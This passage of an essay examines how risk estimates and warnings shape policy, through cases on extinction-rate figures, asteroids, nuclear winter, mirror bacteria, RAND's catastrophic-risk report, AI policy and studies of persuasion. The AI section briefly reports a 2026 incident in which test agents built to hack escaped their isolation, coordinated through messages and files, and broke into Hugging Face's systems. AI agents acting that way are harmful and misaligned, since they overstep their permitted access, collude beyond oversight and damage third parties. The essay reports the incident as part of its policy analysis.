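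A tenfold difference usually matters more for decisions about how much to spend. In Jones's model, a tenfold fall in the risk reduces the optimal spending to zero. A large difference between forecasts can also change which danger ranks first. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, at 4% against 2.1%. An official who accepts their figure for nuclear weapons but prefers the experts' 12% for AI would rank AI first.

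An official who can't tell which group is right can average their estimates, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is to be right. If she thinks the superforecasters (0.4%) and the experts (3%) are equally likely to be right about AI extinction, her own estimate should be 1.7%. If she gives the experts only a one in ten chance of being right, it is still 0.66%, well above the superforecasters' figure. High estimates have a large influence on such averages even when she mostly doubts them. This is reasonable if the experts have evidence for their view, but it also gives anyone who wants to influence her a reason to exaggerate.

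She also needs to know how much a given measure would reduce the risk, and she has even less evidence on that. Saeri and colleagues asked their panel how much safer a general effort would make us, but not which measures would work or how much they would cost. If one adviser thinks a safety rule would remove half the risk and another thinks it would remove a hundredth, their disagreement affects the rule's estimated value more than the gap between 0.4% and 3% does.

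## Case histories of reports and warnings

An expert's estimate of a danger changes nothing until officials decide that they ought to deal with it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon studied how officials reach that decision. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in and around the federal government.

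Kingdon distinguishes a condition from a problem. People put up with conditions, such as bad weather, and a condition becomes a problem only when they think somebody should do something about it. An indicator such as a rising death rate, or a dramatic event such as a plane crash, can persuade them. Meanwhile, specialists work on proposals that nobody in power has asked for, and elections change what politicians want to do. These processes mostly run separately. When people see a problem, a workable proposal exists and politicians want to act, all at the same time, a "policy window" opens briefly and advocates can get the proposal adopted.

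Ines Moreau's plan to screen orders of synthetic DNA might go unused for six years. Then a laboratory accident makes the news in the same month that a new health minister takes office and wants something to announce. The plan may become law by the summer if it is ready, but if Moreau still has to work out who would do the screening, the minister will probably have turned to other things before she finishes.

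Kingdon's account may be too easy to apply after the fact. Something dramatic happens in most years, so a historian can nearly always find an event shortly before a law and conclude that it caused the law. A partial safeguard is to ask, for failures as well as successes, whether there was a numerical estimate of the risk, a mechanism to explain the harm, a remedy, an institution that could apply it, and an event that drew attention.

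| Case | Number | Mechanism | Remedy | Institution | Triggering event |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction compared with car crashes, 2016 | 0.1% a year, an assumption | Several | General advice | None with a duty to act | None |
| Asteroid detection, from 1992 | Based on craters and telescope surveys | Clear | Telescopes | NASA | Near miss in 1989, comet impacts on Jupiter in 1994 |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | Temperatures, but no probability of war | Clear, severity disputed | Large cuts in weapons | Rival governments | None |
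| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | None | Plausible, untested | Don't build them | Laboratories and funders | None |
| US law on catastrophic risk, 2022 | For some hazards | Six hazards | Mostly further study | Federal emergency agency | Covid-19, possibly |
| Artificial intelligence, from 2023 | Many, far apart | Disputed | Disputed | New and changing | ChatGPT, later incidents |

### The extinction rate that nobody had estimated

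The economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government in 2006. Most of the benefits of cutting emissions come late, and Stern thought that a benefit shouldn't count for less merely because people have to wait for it. But humanity might die out before the benefit arrives. He allowed for this by assuming a 0.1% chance of extinction each year. The chance of extinction within a century is then

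1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. Stern had not estimated the 0.1% from evidence. He needed a small number to put in his model.

Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, tried to explain how catastrophic risks relate to each other, what people can do about them and who should do it. They worked at two Oxford groups, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Humanity Institute. Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traces how they used Stern's figure. In the body of the report they wrote that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was technically accurate but misleading. They also gave a separate page to a large quotation that called the figure an "estimate". They added that, if the figure was correct, extinction posed over five times as great a risk to a typical person's life as car crashes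 did.

On 29 April 2016 The Atlantic published Robinson Meyer's article *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* (2016), with the car crash comparison as its subtitle. Meyer wrote that the Stern Review had "estimated" the risk. He gave the yearly chance of dying in a crash as 1 in 9,395, or about 0.01%, which makes extinction more than nine times as likely. The report's "five times" was lower, perhaps because roads are more dangerous in many other countries. Five days later Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes, You’re Just Going to Die*, repeated the claim for Fortune and added an arithmetic error, converting a 1 in 120 lifetime chance of dying in a crash to 1.2% instead of about 0.8%.

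A critic on Tumblr then pointed out that the 0.1% was only an assumption. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues published an erratum that accepted the point and linked to the critique, and they got The Atlantic to change its online text. The magazine's correction misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance", which is ten times too high. Fortune's page still carried the claim without a correction in April 2026.

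Mehta's *Atrocious Math Mars Atlantic “Mass Extinction” Article* lowered the estimate of yearly risk to 0.02%, still about twice Meyer's figure for car crashes. But Mehta counted any event that kills 15% of humanity as extinction, and his adjustments had little more evidence behind them than Stern's assumption.

It is hard to say how much harm the mistake did. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, wrote that it didn't inspire much confidence in "the ethics of existential risk", but nobody measured whether officials or funders came to trust the field less. By 17 May, editors at Bloomberg News had dropped a story about the affair because they thought their readers had lost interest. The attention the report did get was of little use. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues had hoped to persuade people that something could be done, but Geier told his readers to be safe in their cars and not to worry too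 much, since "we're all doomed anyway".

Sandman, who advises organisations on communicating risk, thinks their main argument still holds. People take precautions against car crashes even though a crash is unlikely, so they could also take some against unlikely catastrophes. This argument supports taking some precautions, but how many to take depends on the size of the risk.

The headline's claim was also more defensible than its source. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 1%, or about 0.013% a year, slightly more than Meyer's rate for car crashes. The experts' 6% comes to about 0.08% a year, more than seven times the crash rate. These forecasts are judgements too, whereas the crash figure comes from counting deaths. Meyer's readers could not have known that the headline compared counted deaths with an assumed risk.

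Sandman gives another example of such a mix-up. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran assumptions about a fairly mild influenza pandemic through a computer program. The result was 2 to 7.4 million deaths, which the media widely reported as the agency's prediction.

A sounder figure might not have changed much in 2016. Sandman believes that many people see no way to prevent events like nuclear war or an asteroid impact, and that telling them how serious the danger is won't help.

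### Asteroids

The astronomers Clark Chapman and David Morrison calculated in *Nature* in 1994 that an American had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in an asteroid or comet impact, roughly the same as the chance of dying in a plane crash. They gave a range from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 250,000 because they knew approximately how often large objects hit the Earth but not how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide.

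Astronomers already had a plan for finding dangerous asteroids. In March 1989 an asteroid a few hundred metres wide had passed less than twice as far away as the Moon, and astronomers discovered it only afterwards. The following year Congress asked NASA to study how to find such objects. *The Spaceguard Survey* (1992), which Morrison edited and named after a warning system in a novel by Arthur C. Clarke, recommended six new telescopes around the world. They would cost about $50 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and over 25 years would find nearly all the asteroids wider than a kilometre that could hit the Earth.

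In July 1994 pieces of a comet struck Jupiter and left dark marks as large as the Earth, and a House committee asked NASA for a plan to find the large asteroids within ten years. NASA adopted that goal in 1998 and reached it around 2010. Congress did not pay for the six telescopes, and NASA relied mostly on existing ones. The comet probably helped, but the dates alone don't show how much. Congress had been interested since 1990, and NASA took four years after the impacts to adopt the goal, while the number of known asteroids grew and digital cameras made searches cheaper.

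Timing is also misleading in a later case. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's yearly budget for finding asteroids rose from $4 million in 2009 to $40 million in 2014. The explosion cannot explain the whole increase, because the budget had already reached about $20 million in 2012, when the American government was planning to send astronauts to an asteroid.

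A legal duty also achieved little without money. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find 90% of asteroids wider than 140 metres by 2020. By then, astronomers had found fewer than half.

Asteroid detection costs so little that one country can justify funding it alone, even though each would rather let others pay. Kilometre-wide asteroids hit the Earth about once in 500,000 years. If such an impact killed one American in ten, the expected loss at today's value of a statistical life would be about $970 million a year, nearly a hundred times the yearly cost of running the proposed telescopes. A search reduces that loss only if someone can deflect the asteroids it finds, but even a small chance of deflection would make the search worthwhile for the United States alone. NASA also wanted the work, and no industry stood to lose from it.

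Plans to deflect asteroids raised more objections than plans to detect them. Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in 1994 that anyone who can push an asteroid away from the Earth can also push one towards it. Since large impacts are rare, they thought misuse might be the greater danger. NASA tested a method anyway in 2022 by crashing a spacecraft into a small asteroid that posed no threat. The crash shortened the time the asteroid took to orbit a larger one by about half an hour.

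### Nuclear winter

Sagan had more experience than most scientists of warning the public about a possible catastrophe. In December 1983 he and four colleagues published a model in *Science* of the climate after a nuclear war. In the model, soot from burning cities blocked most of the sunlight. In many of their scenarios, inland temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C and stayed below freezing for months. They did not estimate how likely a war was, but their results implied that a country could destroy itself by attacking even if nobody fired back.

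Sagan had already described the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before the scientific paper appeared. Many scientists disliked this, and some thought he had exaggerated results from a simple model with no oceans. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider reported a more detailed model, in which the oceans kept the land warmer and rain removed some of the soot. They found much milder cooling, which journalists called "nuclear autumn", though they still expected a war to cause widespread hunger. Unlike Stern's 0.1%, Sagan's result came from a calculation that other scientists could repeat and correct.

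Sagan proposed that both sides cut their arsenals below the level that could cause a nuclear winter, which he put very roughly at 500 to 2,000 warheads. The superpowers had tens of thousands. Officials who take a warning seriously may fit it to what they already wanted to do. When Congress required the Defense Department to report on nuclear winter, the department accepted in 1985 that one was possible but concluded that this supported its existing policies, including missile defence.

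The number of warheads in the world began to fall after 1986, and Mikhail Gorbachev said in 2000 that research on nuclear winter by Russian and American scientists had been a great stimulus to act. His statement is better evidence of the research's influence than the timing is, since he and Ronald Reagan made the decisions. But he was recalling events from more than a decade earlier, and he had other strong reasons to cut weapons, such as the state of the Soviet economy. Reagan had wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons before anyone had heard of nuclear winter.

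In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted for a new expert study of the effects of nuclear war. Britain, France and Russia, which all have nuclear weapons, voted against it.

### Mirror life

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against trying to build a bacterium from mirror images of the molecules life uses. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, but life generally uses only one form of each. Proteins, for example, consist of left-handed amino acids. A laboratory might one day build a bacterium entirely from the opposite forms.

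Immune systems recognise bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might therefore infect people, animals and plants without setting off many of their defences, and the viruses that normally kill bacteria probably couldn't attack it. If it found enough food outside the laboratory, it could spread around the world, and nobody would know how to remove it. The scientists thought building one was at least ten years away. They published a technical report of about 300 pages alongside the warning but did not estimate the probability of disaster.

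The 38 scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for it, unless strong new evidence showed that it would be safe. One of them, Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and had given it up. Her involvement made it harder to dismiss the warning as coming from people who knew nothing about the work or had nothing to lose.

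Scientists, funders and officials discussed the warning at conferences in Paris and Manchester in 2025, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. But when the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* announced its yearly assessment of threats to humanity in January 2026, its experts complained that there was still no coordinated international plan. Researchers also disagree about where research should stop. Mirror-image molecules could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror ribosome, the machine that assembles proteins, would make these molecules much easier to produce, but it would also be a step towards a mirror cell.

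The response to the warning about mirror bacteria came faster than NASA's response to *The Spaceguard Survey*, even without a numerical estimate or a triggering event. This was probably largely because no company sells mirror bacteria and few scientists had to change their plans. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders would cost companies money, and campaigners are still waiting for it. Nobody has had to enforce a ban on mirror bacteria against a company or country that badly wants them.

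If the moratorium works, nobody will learn whether the danger was real.

### A law that asked for numbers

The American law of 2022 began as a more ambitious bill, which would have required the President to set up an interagency committee on global catastrophic risk within 90 days. The version in the U.S. Code instead leaves the assessment to Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. It is unusually specific about what the assessment must contain. It requires expert estimates of the total risk over the next 30 years, with separate figures for how likely a catastrophe is and how much harm it would do. For particular threats, it requires such figures only where they are "reasonably feasible and credible". It also requires federal emergency plans to include an annex on catastrophic incidents.

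The two agencies commissioned the assessment from RAND, which examined AI, asteroids and comets, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes. RAND announced the result on 31 October 2024, about ten months after the legal deadline and five days before a presidential election.

RAND's report gave Congress fewer numbers than it had asked for. The summary gives no figure for the total risk, and one part of the report is headed "Why We Do Not Focus on Probabilities". The report does give firm estimates for natural hazards. Supereruptions happen about once in 15,000 years, a 0.2% chance over the next 30, and asteroids about three kilometres wide hit the Earth about once in ten million years. For nuclear war, the report cites published estimates for this century that run from negligible to more than 80%, and it calls the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain". Perhaps nobody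 could honestly have supplied the total that Congress wanted, but the figures are least precise for the hazards that governments could do most about.

RAND concluded that human activity had been raising global catastrophic risk and would probably keep raising it over the next decade. It expected the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes to stay constant or fall. A table lists possible measures against each hazard, including a pause in AI development until safety protocols are in place. RAND marks AI "not applicable" in the row on recovery because it is too uncertain what an AI catastrophe would look like. The recommendations are more cautious and call for further assessments, a larger research programme, more international dialogue, and plans for those risks where the evidence is good enough.

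Little visible action has followed. A new administration took office less than three months later, and FEMA's leaders soon had more urgent concerns than supervolcanoes because the agency's own future was in doubt. President Trump appointed a council to review FEMA. The council released its final report in May 2026 after months of delay, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Disaster Policy Nerds Explain the Good, Bad, and Ugly*. The Congressional Research Service reports that the council wants its changes phased in over two to three years, and that several bills in Congress would fundamentally revise how the agency delivers disaster relief.

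RAND's assessment gave officials little to decide. An official who agreed with all of its summary would still have had to design a programme and find the money for it. *The Spaceguard Survey*, by contrast, had set out for Congress what to buy, how much it would cost and what it would achieve.

### Respectability at Cambridge

In 2013 Price worried that fear of catastrophe had an image problem. He, Rees and Tallinn had founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in November 2012 partly to solve that problem. People associated the subject with films and eccentrics, and the Centre gave it a base at Cambridge and the support of Rees, a former president of the Royal Society.

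The centre's fullest account of what this achieved is the University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk*, an "impact case study" for a 2021 national assessment of research. British universities receive public money based partly on such documents, so they have a strong incentive to present their work favourably. The university wrote the case study, chose the evidence and relied heavily on testimonials from people who had worked with the centre.

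Some of the centre's claims are about activity, such as two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and over 60 visitors, and others are about policy. Its researchers recommended a parliamentary group on future generations in a 2018 paper, then set one up with members of both houses. The group's coordinator says it would not exist without the centre's research. This is believable, since the centre ran the group's secretariat in the first year, but such groups are informal and cannot make policy.

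The group's work also fed into Lord Bird's bill on future generations, which did not become law. He says he would not have started his campaign without the centre, but the idea was already available because Wales had passed a similar law in 2015.

The most impressive claim is about OpenAI. In 2018 the centre helped to write a report on the malicious use of AI, which suggested that researchers should sometimes assess the risks of a result before publishing it. A year later OpenAI held back part of its work on a language model called GPT-2, then released the full model nine months after that. The university says OpenAI held the work back "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". But OpenAI staff had also helped to write the report, and its lead author, Miles Brundage, had joined the company before it made that decision. OpenAI was therefore partly following its own advice, and might have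 done the same without Cambridge.

There is stronger evidence that the subject has become academically respectable. Researchers can now publish on catastrophic risk in established journals, and official bodies ask them for advice. For example, the UN's disaster agency and the International Science Council commissioned *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025), a basic introduction written at the centre. We can't tell how much of the field's growth the centre caused, since other groups were working on the same subject and donors were paying for much of it.

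Being part of a prestigious university doesn't guarantee that an institute will survive either. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford was older than the Cambridge centre and at least as well known, but it closed in 2024. Sandberg (2024) calls his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, "an epitaph".

Respectability also brought academic criticism, some of it from inside the Cambridge centre. *Democratising Risk*, by Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, a researcher at the centre, argues that a "techno-utopian" approach dominates the field, that most people do not share its values, and that it serves elites who contribute to the danger. Tallinn, a co-founder of the centre, was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. The criticism gives officials a reason to ask who chose which risks to focus on, though it doesn't show that those risks are small.

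### Artificial intelligence, 2023 to 2026

On 30 May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement contained no number, mechanism or remedy, so people who disagreed about all three could easily sign it.

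About a week later Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, announced an international summit on AI safety. The statement may have encouraged him, but he had already met the heads of those three companies on 24 May, and in April his government had promised £100 million for a new AI taskforce. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, had also made politicians curious about the technology. At the summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that AI could do serious or even catastrophic harm. Britain turned its taskforce into a permanent institute for testing AI models.

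Published estimates of extinction risk have had little visible effect on the rules that governments made next. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of computing power. California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Companies can measure computing power and courts can count deaths, but neither can check a forecaster's estimate of a 3% risk. The estimates may still have influenced the people who wrote the rules. The MIT Delphi study and the Lancet Commission's findings are too recent to show much effect.

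A US election affected AI policy more than any forecast did. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The next month, at a successor to Sunak's summit in Paris, Trump's vice-president said he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing declaration. AI was no less capable than in 2023, and researchers had not said that the danger had passed. This fits well with Kingdon's account, in which a change in politics can close a policy window while the problem stays the same.

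There is better evidence that warnings from employees changed a rule. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, asked for the right to warn the public about dangers without retaliation. California's 2025 law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. The similarity suggests that the request had some influence, though whistleblower protection is common in American safety law.

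An event of the kind Kingdon describes occurred in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026).

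Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into this attack. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the big AI companies may not have been a response to the attack. An official confirmed the investigation on 30 September, but it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026).

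On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police". The attack, further incidents at OpenAI and public appeals from the industry all came in the weeks before the accord. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that OpenAI called for such rules on 9 September. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for the industry to control its pace. The incidents prompted some of these appeals, so it makes little sense to credit either the incidents or the appeals alone with moving the White House.

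The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. New York's binding law on advanced AI takes effect in January 2027, but the legislature first passed it in June 2025, more than a year before the attack on Hugging Face.

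## Trials of persuasion: what changes minds and decisions

Peter Sandman, the risk adviser who traced the 2016 report's mistaken extinction rate, thinks a correct figure would have persuaded few people either. After more than 40 years of consulting, he has concluded that people often think a risk is serious because they are upset about it, and seldom the other way round. He calls this upset "outrage", which includes fear as well as anger, and it depends on things that a death toll leaves out. Suppose one hazard kills 50 people a year scattered across a country, and another has a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within the next decade. Both have an expected loss of 50 deaths a year, but Sandman thinks people will put up with the scattered deaths and not with the threat to the neighbourhood.

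Extinction should therefore upset people very easily, because it is catastrophic, exotic and memorable. Sandman gives five reasons why it usually doesn't.

### Sandman's five barriers

Some people find the prospect of catastrophe so frightening that they stop thinking about it. Sandman believes this kind of denial was common during the Cold War, and that telling such people how serious the danger is only deepens their denial. Others feel that nothing can be done, or that they can't do anything themselves. Others don't see it as their job, because nobody in particular is responsible for preventing a pandemic in the way that a driver is responsible for not crashing her car. People also round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible".

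The last barrier is that people may dislike the precautions more than the danger. While campaigning for a freeze on nuclear weapons in the 1980s, Sandman met people who agreed that the arms race could end in catastrophe but were more afraid of Soviet domination. He thinks people who would have to give up their cars likewise have a motive to doubt that climate change is serious.

The five barriers are a practitioner's observations, and together they could explain almost any failed warning. When people ignore a warning, a campaigner can say they were too frightened or not frightened enough. But each barrier also implies a prediction, and researchers have tested some of these predictions.

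People may neglect extinction because they think it too unlikely to bother with. The insurance experiments fit this explanation, since many people bid nothing to avoid a rare loss. Coleman's survey fits it less well, because the typical American estimate was a 5% chance of extinction this century, which is far from impossible.

There is less evidence on personal responsibility, since Friedman's survey asked about the government's duty and not people's own.

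The idea that people dismiss a risk because they dislike the precautions has been put to a better test. In 2014 the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay showed Americans the same scientific statement about rising temperatures with one of two proposed remedies. Among Republicans, 22% accepted the statement when the remedy was government regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market. However, American politicians had been fighting over climate change for years, and people may not yet have such firm views about mirror bacteria.

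Related research covers reactance, the resistance people feel when a message seems to threaten their freedom. *Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 sets of results from health communication, with 10,658 participants in total. This research is about pushy language, whereas Sandman's barrier would remain even if a campaigner politely asked people to give up their cars.

### Fear, and being told what works

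Psychologists have tested denial and futility far more thoroughly, because health campaigners have argued for decades about whether to frighten people. In a typical experiment, one group gets a fear appeal, a message that stresses the harm people will suffer if they don't follow its advice, and another gets a milder message or none. The researchers then compare the groups' attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

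*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants. On average, frightening messages had a real but modest effect of d = 0.29, where d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who got the frightening message scored higher than about 61% of those who didn't, compared with 50% if the message had no effect.

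Tannenbaum and colleagues found no drop in effectiveness between moderately and very frightening messages when they looked only at studies that included at least three levels of fear. A drop would be expected if fear tends to end in denial. They also found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired, even though 89 of the 248 studies used messages that explicitly mentioned death.

This evidence counts against denial as the usual reaction, but doesn't rule it out. Only 71 of the studies measured how afraid people were, and a leaflet about sunscreen may never frighten anyone enough to cause the denial Sandman describes. An earlier review, *A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (2000), found that fear leads to avoidance and resistance as well as sensible precautions. An average can hide a minority who turn away from the message while a larger number follow its advice.

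On futility, what matters is what else the message contains. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, Bigsby and Albarracín (2022) separated two kinds of reassurance that earlier reviewers had mostly lumped together. A message can tell people that the remedy works, such as that a tetanus vaccine is the best way to prevent tetanus, or that they are capable of carrying it out, such as that choosing a secure password is easy. Their analysis examined effects on intentions and behaviour across 158 comparisons and 19,736 participants.

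| Content of the frightening message | Effect (d) |
|---|---|
| States that the remedy works | 0.35 |
| Doesn't mention whether the remedy works | 0.18 |
| States that the audience can carry it out | 0.29 |
| Doesn't mention whether the audience can carry it out | 0.31 |

Appeals to fear had about twice the effect when they also said that the remedy works, while encouragement about people's own abilities made no difference. This is fairly good support for half of Sandman's point about futility. But most of the comparison is between different studies, so the messages may have differed in other ways too. The smaller set of experiments that varied this information directly nearly always changed both kinds of reassurance together, and only one varied them independently.

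These results are only distantly relevant to civilisational risk. About 80% of the messages were about health, where people can often reduce their own risk by changing a habit such as smoking, which they can't do with nuclear war. The closest category to our subject is messages about the environment or society, for which Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of only 0.06. An effect of that size would put the average recipient ahead of about 52% of the comparison group. The figure comes from just 11 comparisons, but it is a reason to doubt that the results on cancer, where the effect was 0.55, would carry over.

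Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. The review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles, most of them published since 2020. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It found no difference in tetanus vaccine uptake between people shown a flipchart with a fear appeal and people shown one without.

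The most useful thing campaigners can add to a frightening message seems to be evidence that the remedy works, but for civilisational risk such evidence often doesn't exist. Shulman and Thornley's figure for how much their package would reduce the risk, for example, was a judgement. A campaigner for DNA screening can at least explain how it would stop an attacker, but one who wants "action on AI" can't do the same until she says which action she wants.

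### Ranges, probabilities and explanations

Stating a numerical range only slightly reduces readers' trust in an ordinary statistic and its source, though Rowe and Beard worried that a very wide range would discredit an estimate. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect of ranges in 2020 in five experiments with 5,780 people, using facts such as migration figures and global temperatures. One of the experiments ran on the BBC News website. Readers noticed the uncertainty when they saw a range, but vague wording, such as a remark that the true figure could be higher or lower, reduced their trust more.

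This is useful for anyone tempted to hide her uncertainty to look authoritative. But those ranges were narrow, and statisticians had calculated them from data. A reader who still trusts an unemployment figure with a margin of error may react differently to a range as wide as the one for accidental nuclear war.

Campaigners also have to choose between giving a probability and explaining how the harm would happen. On climate change, explanations and statistics both seem to work. The psychologists Michael Ranney and Dav Clark reported in 2016 that a 400-word explanation of how greenhouse gases trap heat made people more likely to accept that humans are warming the planet. In separate experiments, a few well-chosen statistics had the same effect. But those statistics described warming that has already happened, not the probability of something unprecedented. The warning about mirror bacteria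 drew a fast response without a probability, but heeding it required little of most people.

### How officials revise their beliefs

Studies of officials are more valuable than studies of the public, even when they concern ordinary programmes, because the public doesn't write budgets. For *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Vivalt and Coville recruited 400 people through the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, mostly programme officers and mid-level ministry staff. The rest were researchers and "policy practitioners" such as aid agency staff.

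The participants first estimated how much a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, would raise school enrolment. They did this by spreading probability over a range of possible effects, so the researchers could see how sure they were. They then saw the results of invented studies and gave a new estimate. Vivalt and Coville compared the change with a standard formula for combining old beliefs with new evidence:

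new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = (variance of old belief) / (variance of old belief + variance of study)

The variance measures uncertainty. Suppose an official expects enrolment to rise by 2 percentage points and a study finds a rise of 4. If the study's variance equals that of her own estimate, k is one half and she should revise her estimate to 3. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is one quarter and she should revise it only to 2.5.

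Participants changed their estimates more when results were better than they had expected than when results were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the studies were. In a simulation based on these answers, a typical participant who saw six studies would expect an effect of 4.5 points, while the formula gives 4.1. The range she considered plausible would be 2.2 points wide, when it should be 3.2.

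Neither bias is certain. The preference for good news was clear when the analysis allowed for some careless answers, but could not be distinguished from noise when it kept only those with k between 0 and 1. The neglect of uncertainty was significant in only some analyses. There were too few policymakers to say much about them separately, except that they began with higher and more confident expectations than the researchers, despite knowing less about the programmes.

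Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size than when they saw the equivalent confidence interval, the range that probably contains the true effect. Anyone who reports a trial can apply this by stating the sample size, but it doesn't help with a forecast of extinction, which has no sample. A forecaster could state how many experts she asked, but that would give a misleading impression of precision, because asking more experts does not correct a mistake they all share.

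Uncertainty also affected what people wanted to fund. In another part of the experiment, 308 participants divided money between cash payments, school meals and further research, knowing that the researchers would carry out the decision of one participant chosen at random. Those who saw wide confidence intervals for the cash payments allocated 8.4 percentage points less to the payments and 5.7 points more to research. Officials who receive an honest but very uncertain estimate of a catastrophe may respond similarly by commissioning another report. RAND likewise called for more research in its assessment for Congress.

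### The mayors of Brazil

The best evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil, where mayors control local taxes and researchers can compare 5,570 municipalities. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments run with the municipalities' national confederation.

In one experiment by Hjort and colleagues, 764 officials from 579 municipalities, most of them mayors, estimated how much a programme for young children would improve test scores. They could then give up tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States to learn the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, which suggests that they wanted to know the result. After seeing it, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, though about a quarter of them didn't change their estimates at all. They gave more weight to larger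 studies, but not as much more as the difference in size justified. Unlike Vivalt and Coville, Hjort and colleagues found no preference for good news. They also found no sign that officials favoured results that confirmed what they already thought.

The other experiment measured what mayors did. The researchers randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors due to attend a 2016 convention in Brasília and invited them to a 45-minute session on raising tax revenue. An instructor explained that simple reminder letters had increased tax payment in several trials, showed a sample letter and handed out a short brief. Of those invited, 37.9% came.

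Interviewers who didn't know which mayors had been invited telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later. About 32% of municipalities in the comparison group were using reminders. Hjort and colleagues estimate that attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from just below zero to about 21 points. Most invited mayors stayed away, so the invitation itself raised adoption by only about 4 points.

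Still, some municipalities probably changed a policy because of a single short meeting, and few campaigners can show such an effect. Tax officials who hadn't attended also had more accurate beliefs about the letters, so the information evidently spread. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election were as likely to attend as the others, and weren't clearly less likely to adopt the letters. This is evidence against the view that politicians act only for votes, but it is weak because only about 16% of the mayors couldn't stand again.

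Hjort and colleagues caution that some mayors may simply have learned that reminder letters existed, and that a recommendation without any research might have worked just as well. The letters were also very easy to argue for, because they cost little, offended hardly anyone, and brought in extra money while the mayor was still in office.

A session like this might have persuaded Ines Moreau to send reminder letters if she had been a Brazilian mayor. Like the letters, her plan to screen DNA orders has the advantage of being specific and fairly cheap. But companies will object to it, and if it works, there will be no visible result. A trial of research on tax letters is weak evidence about whether a minister would accept that trade-off.

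When Sandman says that teaching people the statistics does "shockingly little good", he means statistics about how large a danger is. The mayors don't refute him, because they learned how well a remedy works. Friedman's survey supports Sandman on the size of dangers, because people's knowledge of death tolls had little to do with what they wanted to fund. Campaigners may have been supplying the less useful kind of number. Nobody has tested this directly for a catastrophic risk, though a few hours with the same officials would be enough.

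### Messages about AI and extinction

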